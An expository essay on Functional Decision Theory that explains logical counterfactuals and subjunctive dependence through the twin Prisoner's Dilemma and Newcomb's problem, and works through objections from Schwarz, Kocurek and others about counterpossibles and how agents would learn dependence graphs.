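# Logical counterfactuals in Functional Decision Theory and the dependence between two agents' choices

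## What does Functional Decision Theory ask an agent to imagine when she chooses?

Functional Decision Theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that competes with two older ones, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set it out in *Functional Decision Theory*, where they treat a choice as the output of a *decision function*, a mathematical function that takes in an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. An agent who follows FDT picks the output that would have the best consequences if every computation of that function returned it. To compare the options, she has to imagine the function returning each of them in turn, although it returns only one on any given input. FDT therefore requires *logical counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would be true if a mathematical function had an output that it does not have.

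All three theories are versions of expected utility theory and share most of their components. An agent has a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much she values it. She also has a *prior*, the probability distribution she starts from. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if she performs the act.

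The last phrase matters. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich gives the example of a student who reasons that if he is going to pass his exam then studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail then studying is wasted effort too, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to forget that studying makes passing more likely. Put invented numbers on it: passing is worth 100, studying costs 10, and the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.4 without. Studying then has an expected utility of 80 and idling one of 40. Yudkowsky and Soares write the general rule as

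$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j; x)\cdot U(o_j)$$

where *a* is an act, the *o*'s are the possible outcomes, *x* is what the agent has observed and *U* is her utility function. The hooked arrow stands for "if she did *a*, this would be the outcome". The three theories agree on everything in this formula except how to read the arrow.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin

In most decisions the readings give the same advice. They come apart when an agent's choice goes together with some event that the choice does not cause, and Yudkowsky and Soares open with a case of this kind. Ann and Bob sit in separate rooms with no way to communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, for the following payoffs, in which dollars stand for utility:

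| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Ann $0, Bob $1,001,000 |
| Ann defects | Ann $1,001,000, Bob $0 | $1,000 each |

Ann and Bob are psychological twins. They reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both of them know it.

Suppose Ann follows causal decision theory and asks what her physical act would cause. Nothing she does in her room affects Bob in his, so the probability *p* she gives to his cooperating is the same whether she cooperates or defects. Cooperating has an expected value of $1,000,000*p*. Defecting has an expected value of $1,001,000*p* + $1,000(1 − *p*), or $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. Defecting is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*, so Ann defects. Bob reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

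An evidential decision theorist asks which act would be the best news. She reads the arrow as ordinary conditional probability, the probability that Bob cooperates given what Ann does. For twins, this is close to 1 if Ann cooperates and close to 0 if she defects. The expected payoff is therefore about $1,000,000 for cooperating and about $1,000 for defecting, so the evidential decision theorist cooperates.

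Ann also cooperates if she follows FDT, but for a different reason. She notices that Bob is going through the same reasoning as she is, so she asks how that shared reasoning should end. If it ends in cooperation, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000; if it ends in defection, both defect and she gets $1,000. She excludes the two outcomes in which one twin gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing, because they would require the same function to return two different answers to the same question. MIRI describes each agent in such a pair as effectively choosing for both.

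FDT and evidential decision theory agree about the twin, but they disagree in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Ann has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how Ann would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the house is clean and Ann will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. The letter arrives. An evidential decision theorist pays, because if she pays, the house must be clean. An agent who follows FDT refuses, because she sees that the output of her decision function affects whether the predictor writes to her but not whether her house has termites. Similarly, she cooperates with Bob because he computes her function, not because cooperation would be good news.

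Causal decision theorists are still not persuaded. Weirich writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that cooperating with a twin is "auspicious but not efficacious". In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma on the usual assumptions about what the players want. He also observes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on the closely related Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected the agent to take a visible $1,000 as well.

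### From the act to the function

In causal decision theory, an agent imagines varying her physical act, while in FDT she imagines varying the output of her decision function. Ann's act is something her body does in one room at one time, but the output of her decision function is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares compare agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, and the comparison also applies to the twins. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work, both will show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. A person who has read the answer on one can be fairly sure what the other shows, though no signal has passed between them. On this view, a causal decision theorist who imagines defecting while holding Bob's choice fixed at cooperation is imagining that one working calculator shows 3159 and the other shows 7336 for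 the same sum.

Proponents of FDT also explain this using the distinction between types and tokens, which they take from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter *a*, three separate marks on the page, but the letter is a single type. Ann's act and Bob's act are likewise two tokens of one type. An agent who follows causal decision theory imagines changing the token in her own room, while an agent who follows FDT imagines changing the type, which changes every token. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, sums this up as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

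Ann asks what would happen if the procedure she is now running came to a different conclusion, not if she used a different procedure. The result is a recommendation about an action, though the slogan is easily mistaken for advice to become a different sort of reasoner.

The idea that an agent can settle what her double does without causing it is older than FDT. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe in two halves, with a perfect double of himself in the other half. If he wants a bird killed in that half, he need only throw a stone in the right way in his own. He called this "quasi-causing" and held that it is as good as causing for getting things done.

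### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. They define FDT by analogy with causal decision theory, with subjunctive dependence in place of causal dependence. An agent who imagines the function producing a different output should imagine changes in everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and in nothing else.

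Causal dependence is one kind of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else had the display been different. But subjunctive dependence can exist without a causal link. Suppose explorers found two calculators doing the same sum at opposite ends of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently. The displays would agree even though these calculators, unlike most on Earth, had no shared history that could be a common cause.

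Two things can match by coincidence without either depending on the other. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and one in Tokyo happens to be pink too. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. *Cheating Death in Damascus* applies the same point to a choice, using a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, that the agent has blue eyes, and that she knows the predictor went by eye colour alone. The prediction may well be right, but it does not depend on her reasoning, so under FDT she should take both boxes.

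A cosmic ray might flip a digit in one of the calculators, or an observer might misread a display. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that such errors weaken the dependence but don't destroy it. The predictor in the standard Newcomb's problem can also make errors. If it models the agent's reasoning and is right 99% of the time, an agent who follows FDT expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one.

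### The formula

To turn this into a procedure, Yudkowsky and Soares start from a standard equation for causal decision theory,

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a \in A}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ E\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\big)$$

in which ACT is a variable for the agent's physical act and OBS one for her observations. They then change the place where the agent intervenes:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a \in A}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ E\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

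The symbols have these meanings:

- *A* is the set of actions open to the agent and *a* is any one of them. "Argmax" picks out the action for which the quantity to its right is largest.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and *E* is its expectation, the probability-weighted average.
- *P* is the agent's prior. It covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones, so it includes a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all the probability on 7336. Because *V* takes its values from her utility function, *P* also carries information about what she wants.
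- *G* is the *dependence graph*, a diagram of which variables change when a *logical variable* changes, that is, a variable that stands for the value of a mathematical expression.
- *x* is what she has observed.
- *do* marks an *intervention*: she sets a variable by hand, cuts its links to whatever normally fixes it, and updates only what lies downstream of it in *G*.

When Ann sets the variable to "cooperate", both her act and her twin Bob's change accordingly in *G*, and *V* is $1,000,000. When she sets it to "defect", *V* is $1,000, so the function returns "cooperate".

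"FDT" appears on both sides of the equation. On the left, it is the action the agent ends up with. Inside the brackets, it names a variable in her model, her *decision variable*, which stands for that action while she is still working it out. This circularity is harmless because she can have a variable for the output before she knows its value. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 also shows how to construct data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

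The underlines mean that the variable's name contains the actual contents of *P*, *G* and *x*, much as someone numbering her files writes "file 3" on the third one instead of "file *n*". The name of Ann's decision variable therefore includes her own prior, graph and observations. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to describe what happens when an agent learns something new. An agent who follows FDT moves to a different variable, the one with the new observation in its name, whereas a causal decision theorist updates her probabilities.

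They acknowledge that Ann needs a correct *G* before she can use the formula, and that they have no general method for building one. They call finding such a method perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares also says that nobody yet knows how to account for these wider dependencies in general, though the simple cases are clear enough.

If Bob is Ann's exact twin, with the same *P*, *G* and *x*, his choice is the value of the same variable as hers, so setting that variable fixes both choices. Now suppose Bob cares a little more about money than Ann does, or starts from slightly different beliefs. Causal decision theory still has an easy answer, because it never treated Bob's choice as depending on Ann's, however alike they were. Evidential decision theory does too, because Ann only has to check how strongly the two choices are correlated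 in her prior. FDT has no ready answer, because its formula, read literally, now assigns Bob's choice to a variable with a different name.

FDT's proponents clearly want some link between the two agents' choices to remain. Levinstein and Soares describe the twin as running "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and they concede that a full statement of FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to later work. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) has the agent update her beliefs about decision functions "correlated with our own". But correlation cannot be the whole answer, because it led the evidential decision theorist to pay in response to the termite letter.

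FDT's ability to handle error doesn't help either. A calculator that gets 6288 + 1048 wrong once in a hundred tries is still computing that sum, but a calculator given 6288 + 1049 is computing a different one, however reliable it is. If Ann imagines the first sum coming out differently, it is unclear what she should imagine about the second.

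## How does setting one logical variable change another?

In FDT, setting one logical variable changes another only if a path of arrows in the dependence graph *G* leads from the first to the second. Yudkowsky and Soares set the variable with the *do* operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal graphs. In Newcomb's problem, the graph is easy to draw and the procedure gives a definite answer. Difficulty arises when two agents have separate decision variables.

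### Setting the variable in Newcomb's problem

Suppose Ann faces the two boxes, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Each variable in her model is a *node* in the graph. One arrow runs from her decision variable to her act. Another runs from it to the prediction, because the predictor works from an accurate model of her decision function. The prediction determines whether the closed box is full, and the contents of the box and her act together determine her payoff. To evaluate taking one box, Ann goes through these steps:

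1. She sets her decision variable to "one box".
2. She follows the arrow to her act, which becomes taking one box.
3. She follows the arrow to the prediction, which becomes "one box" with probability 0.99. The closed box is therefore full with probability 0.99.
4. She works out the average payoff: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

She then repeats the calculation with her decision variable set to "two boxes". Her act changes to taking both boxes, and the probability that the closed box is full drops to 0.01, so the average payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The predictor's reliability does not depend on her decision variable, so it stays at 99% in both calculations. Ann takes one box because its average payoff is higher.

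A causal decision theorist sets the node for her act instead, and the only arrow leaving that node goes to her payoff. The probability that the closed box is full therefore stays the same, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

By the end of her reasoning, Ann is almost certain that she will take one box, and so about 99% sure that the closed box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to change her mind and take the visible $1,000 as well. To work out what would happen if she took both boxes, she has to imagine her decision function returning "two boxes", and in her graph that probably leaves the closed box empty, however sure she is that it is in fact full. She constructs this imagined case from her beliefs in order to reach a decision, but she does not believe it, and they compare it to notes on scratch paper.

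The result depends on the arrow from the decision variable to the prediction. The smoking lesion problem, an old test case in decision theory, is set in an imaginary world where a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking does no harm and is worth $1,000, while escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. These are the probabilities and payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of taking both boxes and cancer in place of an empty box. But a lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so an agent who follows FDT draws no arrow from her decision variable to the cancer, and she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lesion problem is badly confused in other ways and would like philosophers to abandon it. Still, it shows that two problems can have the same probabilities but require opposite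 choices because their graphs differ.

### How strong must the dependence be?

Now return to the Prisoner's Dilemma and give Ann and Bob separate decision variables, as the formula requires once they differ in their priors or utility functions. Let *r*<sub>C</sub> be the probability that Bob cooperates if Ann sets her variable to "cooperate", and *r*<sub>D</sub> the probability that he cooperates if she sets it to "defect". Yudkowsky and Soares do not work this case out, so the condition below is a calculation from their payoffs and not a result of theirs. The two expected utilities are

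$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,r_C$$

$$EU(\text{defect}) = 1{,}001{,}000\,r_D + 1{,}000\,(1 - r_D) = 1{,}000{,}000\,r_D + 1{,}000$$

and Ann cooperates only if

$$r_C - r_D > 0.001$$

For an exact twin the difference is 1, far more than she needs. With these payoffs, Ann's choice depends only on how much her setting changes the chance that Bob cooperates, not on how cooperative he is overall. If he cooperates with probability 0.99 whatever she does, she expects $990,000 from cooperating and $991,000 from defecting, so she defects. If he cooperates with probability 0.002 when she cooperates and never when she defects, she expects $2,000 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting, so she cooperates even though he will almost certainly defect. The threshold is this low because Bob's cooperation is worth a thousand times as much to Ann as the extra money she gets by defecting.

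When the payoffs are less lopsided, cooperation requires a closer link between the two choices. Suppose a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If Bob's choice matches Ann's with probability *r* whichever way she sets her variable, her expected payoff is 3*r* from cooperating and 5(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 5 − 4*r*, from defecting. She cooperates only if *r* exceeds 5/7, about 0.71. If the chance of a match depends on her choice, let *r*<sub>C</sub> and *r*<sub>D</sub> be the probabilities that Bob cooperates when she cooperates and when she defects. She then cooperates only if 3*r*<sub>C</sub> exceeds 4*r*<sub>D</sub> + 1. Even if Bob is sure to cooperate when she does, she should defect unless the chance that he cooperates when she defects is below one half.

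Proponents have used examples of imperfect matching to argue that this reasoning applies to more than perfect copies. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an earlier report from MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) hold that it seems prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is sure to match your action 90% of the time. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperation is better if the probability of a match exceeds 75%. The threshold is the same for the payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1 in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, which considers two agents whose decisions are "80% correlated". An agent who sets her decision variable to "cooperate" there gives her opponent an 80% chance of cooperating, and her expected payoff is 5.8, compared with 5.2 for defecting. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the 80% correlation, which describes how often the two choices go together,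 also gives the probability of one choice when an agent sets the other.

The two are easy to confuse because they lead to the same threshold. Lewis (1979) reached that threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, 38 years before the FDT paper. He argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb's problems side by side, in which each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reports an objection that this overlooks differences in what the agents know in the two problems, but the arithmetic behind the threshold holds whether or not the objection is right.

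Lewis averages an agent's confidence that the prediction is right given that she takes her thousand dollars and her confidence that it is right given that she declines it. Declining has the higher evidential expected value only if this average exceeds 0.5005, which is (1 + 1,000/1,000,000)/2. For Ann and Bob, the average is (*r*<sub>C</sub> + 1 − *r*<sub>D</sub>)/2, which exceeds 0.5005 exactly when *r*<sub>C</sub> − *r*<sub>D</sub> exceeds 0.001.

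However, Lewis was writing about conditional degrees of belief, here how likely Ann thinks Bob is to cooperate given that she has cooperated. He did not think she should act on them, and held that defecting is rational however alike the prisoners are. For him, 0.5005 was only the point above which evidential and causal reasoning disagree. An agent who follows FDT puts different numbers into the same inequality, and those numbers depend on how her graph connects the two decision variables.

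### Four ways to connect two choices

Ann's graph could represent her relation to Bob in any of four ways:

| Arrangement | What happens to Bob's choice when Ann sets her decision variable |
|---|---|
| One shared node | It takes the same value as hers |
| An arrow from Ann's variable to Bob's | It changes in whatever way her model specifies |
| A common parent with an arrow to each | Nothing |
| No link | Nothing |

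Soares and Fallenstein draw the dilemma between identical agents with a shared node for their algorithm. One arrow runs from this node to the agent's act and another to her opponent's. Ann and Bob can't share a node in this way once the formula gives each of them a separate variable.

An arrow from Ann's variable to Bob's makes sense if his function contains hers. He might work out what she will do and copy it, in which case *r*<sub>C</sub> is 1 and *r*<sub>D</sub> is 0, just as for a twin. He might instead do the opposite, in which case *r*<sub>C</sub> is 0 and *r*<sub>D</sub> is 1, and Ann gets $1,001,000 by defecting. Her model must therefore contain the probability of each of his choices given each of hers, as well as the arrow. If Ann's function contains Bob's, the arrow runs from his variable to hers, and she cuts it when she intervenes.

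Correlation and intervention differ most clearly when two functions have a common parent. Suppose both functions begin by running the same subroutine, which recommends either cooperation or defection, and then each adds considerations of its own. (Two functions that approximate the same ideal theory might also be related in this way.) To use invented numbers, suppose Ann thinks the subroutine is equally likely to recommend either act. Each function follows the recommendation with probability 0.9, independently of the other.

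If Ann learns that she has cooperated, the subroutine has probably recommended cooperation, so she expects Bob to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she learns that she has defected, that probability is 0.18. An evidential decision theorist therefore expects $820,000 from cooperating and $181,000 from defecting, and cooperates. Under FDT's formula, Ann sets her own decision variable and cuts the arrow from the subroutine to it. Setting the variable therefore doesn't change the probabilities for the subroutine or for Bob, who cooperates with probability 0.5 either way. She expects $500,000 from cooperating and $501,000 from defecting, so she defects.

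This result is awkward for proponents of FDT, who want agents with nearly the same reasoning to cooperate. Ann could reach cooperation by setting the subroutine's output instead of her own, but under the formula she intervenes on her own decision variable.

When the two agents' choices are not linked, FDT gives the same advice as causal decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, an FDT agent who meets a causal decision theorist has no arrow in her model from her decision variable to her opponent's act, so she holds that act fixed and defects.

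A full description of the two agents doesn't always settle which causal graph is right. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show this for a twin with identical source code. Their graphs include separate nodes for each agent's act and for her policy, the rule that determines the act. The code compiles into one policy for the agent and an identical one for her twin. Intervening on the agent's policy could mean changing only what this one compilation produced. The source code is then a common parent of the two policies, so the twin's policy stays as it was and the agent defects. Intervening could also mean changing how the code compiles everywhere, in which case an arrow runs from her policy to her twin's and she cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues call these a physical and a logical notion of causality, and they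 take FDT to rely on the logical one. Both graphs are consistent with everything anyone could observe about the twins, whose choices always match.

### Where the graph comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not need a graph. They describe an operator, called *true*, that would take any logical sentence and update an agent's prior to represent the case in which the sentence is true. The agent could then ask, for example, how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Since it isn't clear how to define the operator, they require the graph, *G*, as an input. They point out that causal decision theory also needs a graph as an input.

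The comparison helps FDT less than it might seem, because causal decision theorists can say how to learn their graph. MacDermott and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the experimenter finds agents who are similar to the decision-maker and face the same problem, assigns each of them an act at random, and records what they receive. She has to make the assignments from outside the situation, so that a predictor like Newcomb's cannot foresee them. An evidential decision theorist only has to observe what similar agents choose and how they fare.

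Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal decision theory has a difficulty too, because an agent consists of transistors or neurons and it is not obvious how to draw a graph in which her act is a single node. But once a causal decision theorist has chosen the nodes, she can run an experiment to find out whether one affects another. MacDermott and colleagues find no equivalent for logical variables. They say that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would find out what the theory requires her to know.

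The methods used to study causes do not carry over to logical variables, because a function has only one output for each input. A researcher who wants to know whether smoking causes cancer can compare smokers with non-smokers, but 6288 + 1048 comes to 7336 on every correct run, so there is no second group to compare. Tampering with a calculator until it shows 3159 changes the machine but not the sum. Similarly, an experimenter who makes Ann cooperate or defect on the toss of a coin learns what Ann's act causes, and one who rewrites Ann's reasoning learns about a different function. Neither experimenter learns what Bob would do if Ann's own function returned something else on the same input.

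Ann could look for variation elsewhere, by watching many pairs of agents who resemble herself and Bob. Suppose half of the agents in her position cooperate, and Bob's counterparts cooperate 82% of the time when Ann's cooperate and 18% of the time when Ann's defect. The common subroutine would produce these frequencies, but so would an arrow from Ann's variable to Bob's, with *r*<sub>C</sub> at 0.82 and *r*<sub>D</sub> at 0.18. Watching more pairs would make the frequencies more precise without favouring either graph, and Ann should defect if the graph with the common subroutine is right but cooperate if the one with the arrow is. If the variables were physical, an experimenter could decide between the graphs by setting Ann's variable and watching Bob's.

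Logic gives little help with the direction of an arrow either. Causes usually come before their effects, but mathematical facts don't happen at particular times. Entailment can also hold in both directions, as it does between 6288 + 1048 = 7336 and 1048 + 6288 = 7336. Even an entailment that seems to run one way has this problem. Suppose Ann can prove that if her function returns "cooperate", then Bob's does too. It follows that if Bob's function returns "defect", then so does hers. These two statements are logically equivalent, yet the first suggests an arrow from Ann's variable to Bob's and the second suggests an arrow from Bob's to Ann's. The direction matters because setting Ann's variable cuts any arrow pointing into it, so her setting affects Bob's variable only if the arrow points from hers to his.

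MacDermott and colleagues draw the graph from the deciding agent's point of view, so the arrow always leaves her policy. They mention that one could instead imagine each twin's policy influencing the other's, but this would form a loop, which their graphs do not allow. Their convention is reasonable for agents with identical source code, whose choices clearly must match. For agents who are merely similar, it determines which way an arrow would point, but not whether to draw one or what values to give *r*<sub>C</sub> and *r*<sub>D</sub>.

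Proponents of FDT have known about this gap for as long as they have used such graphs. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that it was not entirely clear how to encode logical relations in a graph, or how a change should spread through the graph after an agent intervenes on a node. Yudkowsky and Soares were unsure whether Pearl's framework could provide a satisfactory method. In 2020, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* still described the theory's biggest open problem as the lack of any way to detect such dependencies from raw data. In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues concluded that solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

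## What else changes when a false statement about a function is supposed true?

Suppose Ann's decision function returns "cooperate". It does so by mathematical necessity, so it does not return "defect" on the same inputs in any possible world. "If Ann's function returned 'defect', Bob would defect too" is therefore a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose if-clause is impossible. Ann relies on such conditionals whenever she sets her decision variable to an output that her function does not have. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

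On the usual theory of counterfactuals, developed by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a conditional is true if its conclusion holds in the possible worlds most like ours where its if-clause holds. If there are no such worlds, the conditional is true by default. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, give two examples: if Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised, and if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. The first sounds true and the second sounds false, but on the usual theory both are true because nobody can square the circle.

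An agent who follows FDT can't use a theory like that. It would imply both that Ann would have got $1,000 if her function had returned "defect" and that she would have got $1,001,000 if it had, so she couldn't compare defecting with cooperating.

### The neighbouring sum

A pair of sums shows the difficulty. In fact, 6288 + 1048 is 7336 and 6288 + 1049 is 7337. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, what would 6288 + 1049 be? The answer is 7338 if we keep the rule that raising a number by one raises the sum by one, but 7337 if we keep every other sum as it is.

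Both answers lead to a contradiction if one keeps reasoning from them. Applying the rule downwards gives 6288 + 0 = 6289 after 1,048 steps. Adding zero changes nothing, so 6288 = 6289 and 0 = 1. Keeping the other sums makes 7337 the answer to both 6288 + 1048 and 6288 + 1049, so 1048 = 1049 and again 0 = 1.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, a principle called *explosion*. Ann can infer "0 = 1 or Bob cooperates" from "0 = 1", because an "or" statement is true if either half is. She also knows that 0 is not 1, which leaves "Bob cooperates". She can derive "Bob defects" in the same way. To get a useful answer from a false supposition, she has to stop drawing consequences somewhere, and arithmetic does not determine where.

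*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay from August 2025 or later, lists five ways to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The equation might be false with no change in what the symbols mean, in which case no number equals itself. Addition might work normally except on this pair of numbers, or "+" might stand for a different operation. The numeral "1048" might name a different number. Or people might write the right side of equations in base 16. The essay then raises the parallel question of whether FDT, if it recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, would be using a different procedure or the same procedure with an exception for this one input.

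Ann faces this choice when Bob is nearly identical to her. Her function on her inputs is like 6288 + 1048, and his is like 6288 + 1049. His output should change with hers if she holds fixed the general way of reasoning they share, but it stays the same if she holds fixed every output except her own.

### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that there are no good models for supposing impossible propositions. He begins with explosion, the principle that everything follows from a contradiction. Mathematicians suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, such as that there is a largest prime. They accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, even if B is absurd. An FDT agent who did the same would have to accept that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the closed box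 would be empty, but also that it would contain a million dollars and a round square.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent. Suppose Ann is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. They entail that 6288 + 1048 is not 7337, so she must give that statement a probability of 1 too. If she now supposes that the sum is 7337 while remaining certain of the axioms, she gives two incompatible statements a probability of 1 each, for a total of 2. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by the decision theorist James Joyce covers FDT. The theorem derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on preferences and beliefs, but Schwarz replies that it assumes that probabilities stay coherent when an agent supposes something.

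Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, offers an answer to this part of the objection by distinguishing the agent's use of "not" and "and" from the theorist's. When an agent supposes something impossible, her words may change their meaning while the theorist's keep theirs. She can then be certain of both a sentence and what she calls its negation, but her probabilities still add up to 1 when the theorist applies the classical "not". Arithmetic symbols can shift in the same way. If "+" meant "add the two numbers and then add one", 6288 + 1048 would be 7337 without anything impossible happening.

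This repairs the probabilities but doesn't determine which reinterpretation to use. With the new meaning of "+", 6288 + 1049 is 7338. If instead only the numeral "1048" changes, to mean 1049, then 6288 + 1048 is still 7337, but so is 6288 + 1049. Kocurek says that which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on context, and he concedes that in a sense the problem remains. The repair also doesn't address the second part of Schwarz's case against applying Joyce's theorem. In some blackmail cases, an agent who supposes that FDT recommends refusing should conclude that nobody would blackmail her, so she would never get to refuse. That conflicts with another of the theorem's conditions.

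Schwarz's remaining worry is the most relevant to Ann and Bob. Suppose FDT in fact outputs B on a problem P and B′ on a different problem P′. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT outputs A on P may still hold fixed that it outputs B′ on P′. If she may not, he points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

As an invented example, suppose a shop offers Ann an umbrella for $10. It is worth $8 to her, and she will face Newcomb's problem later that day. She might imagine that a function that declined the umbrella would be so unlike hers that it would also take both boxes. Declining then appears to cost her $979,000, because she expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she buys the umbrella even though it is worth $2 less to her than its price.

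Holding fixed the function's outputs on all other problems would avoid this, but it would also fix Bob's output, since his inputs are slightly different and his problem is therefore also a P′. Ann would then defect. Proponents of FDT need a rule that lets Bob's output change with Ann's but doesn't affect her later choice between the boxes. Soares and Fallenstein had already asked how one algorithm's violation of the laws of logic would affect other algorithms, and which laws it would violate, though they were not sure that the questions were meaningful.

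### The replies of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

This reply works as long as the reasoner does not know which statement is false, because until then she cannot use the false statement to derive a contradiction, and from that any statement at all. Someone who knows how addition works but has not done either sum can say, without contradicting herself, that if 6288 + 1048 is 7337 then 6288 + 1049 is 7338. *Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this a rule: a logical counterfactual is valid only while the agent does not know it to be false.

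But Ann's ignorance may not last. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to keep asking what would happen if her function returned "two boxes", even when she is almost certain that she will take one box. By contrast, a mathematician who has refuted a conjecture stops asking what would be true if it held, except to explain the refutation. The answers also depend on what the reasoner knows. Someone who remembers that 6288 + 1049 is 7337, and who knows the rule, will conclude that 6288 + 1048 cannot be 7337. Similarly, Ann would change her view of her link with Bob if she learned what he was going to do. An agent who reasons this way treats the supposition as information, which brings her close to the evidential version of FDT.

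Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT agents need only a narrow class of counterpossibles, such as how a predictor's prediction would change if the agent's function had a different output. When a predictor has an accurate model of Ann, her question is like asking what another calculator would show for the same sum, and she need not ask about any other sum. This restriction does not help with Bob, because his choice is like the answer to a similar but different sum.

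They add that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and at working out the consequences. This is some evidence that workable heuristics exist, but a heuristic for dealing with predictors may not work for dealing with agents who merely resemble the person using it.

### Supposing that Ann were a different agent

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. Ann could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who defects in this problem. Such agents are possible, so the supposition violates no laws of logic.

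Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal and rejected it. In their variant of FDT, an agent goes through a list of decision functions, asks what would happen if she used each one, and copies the best. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function she actually uses, which is the one that goes through the list. For the prediction to change, she must imagine that predictors of her actual function predict as if it behaved differently, so the proposal still requires an impossible supposition.

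Kocurek thinks most agents can avoid it. In his view, whether a different output is possible depends on how one reads the phrase "my decision algorithm". If it names the particular function Ann actually uses, a different output is impossible. But it can also describe whichever function she uses in the situation she is imagining, much as "the winner" describes different people in different imagined races. On this descriptive reading, she imagines a world in which she has always reasoned differently, and a predictor who examined her there would have found the other function. Kocurek, himself a causal decision theorist, argues that this reading gives the verdicts FDT's proponents want, including taking one box.

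Kocurek allows that some agents still need counterpossibles, namely those who are certain which function they use and certain that they would still be using it if it returned something else. Few people are in this position, though someone might get there through years of therapy or invasive brain scans. He thinks it is more reasonable to assume such certainty for artificial agents that can read their own source code. One suggestion for these agents, from a discussion of the forum post *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, is to imagine that the source code itself depends on the policy, which avoids the incoherence of imagining the same code producing a different result.

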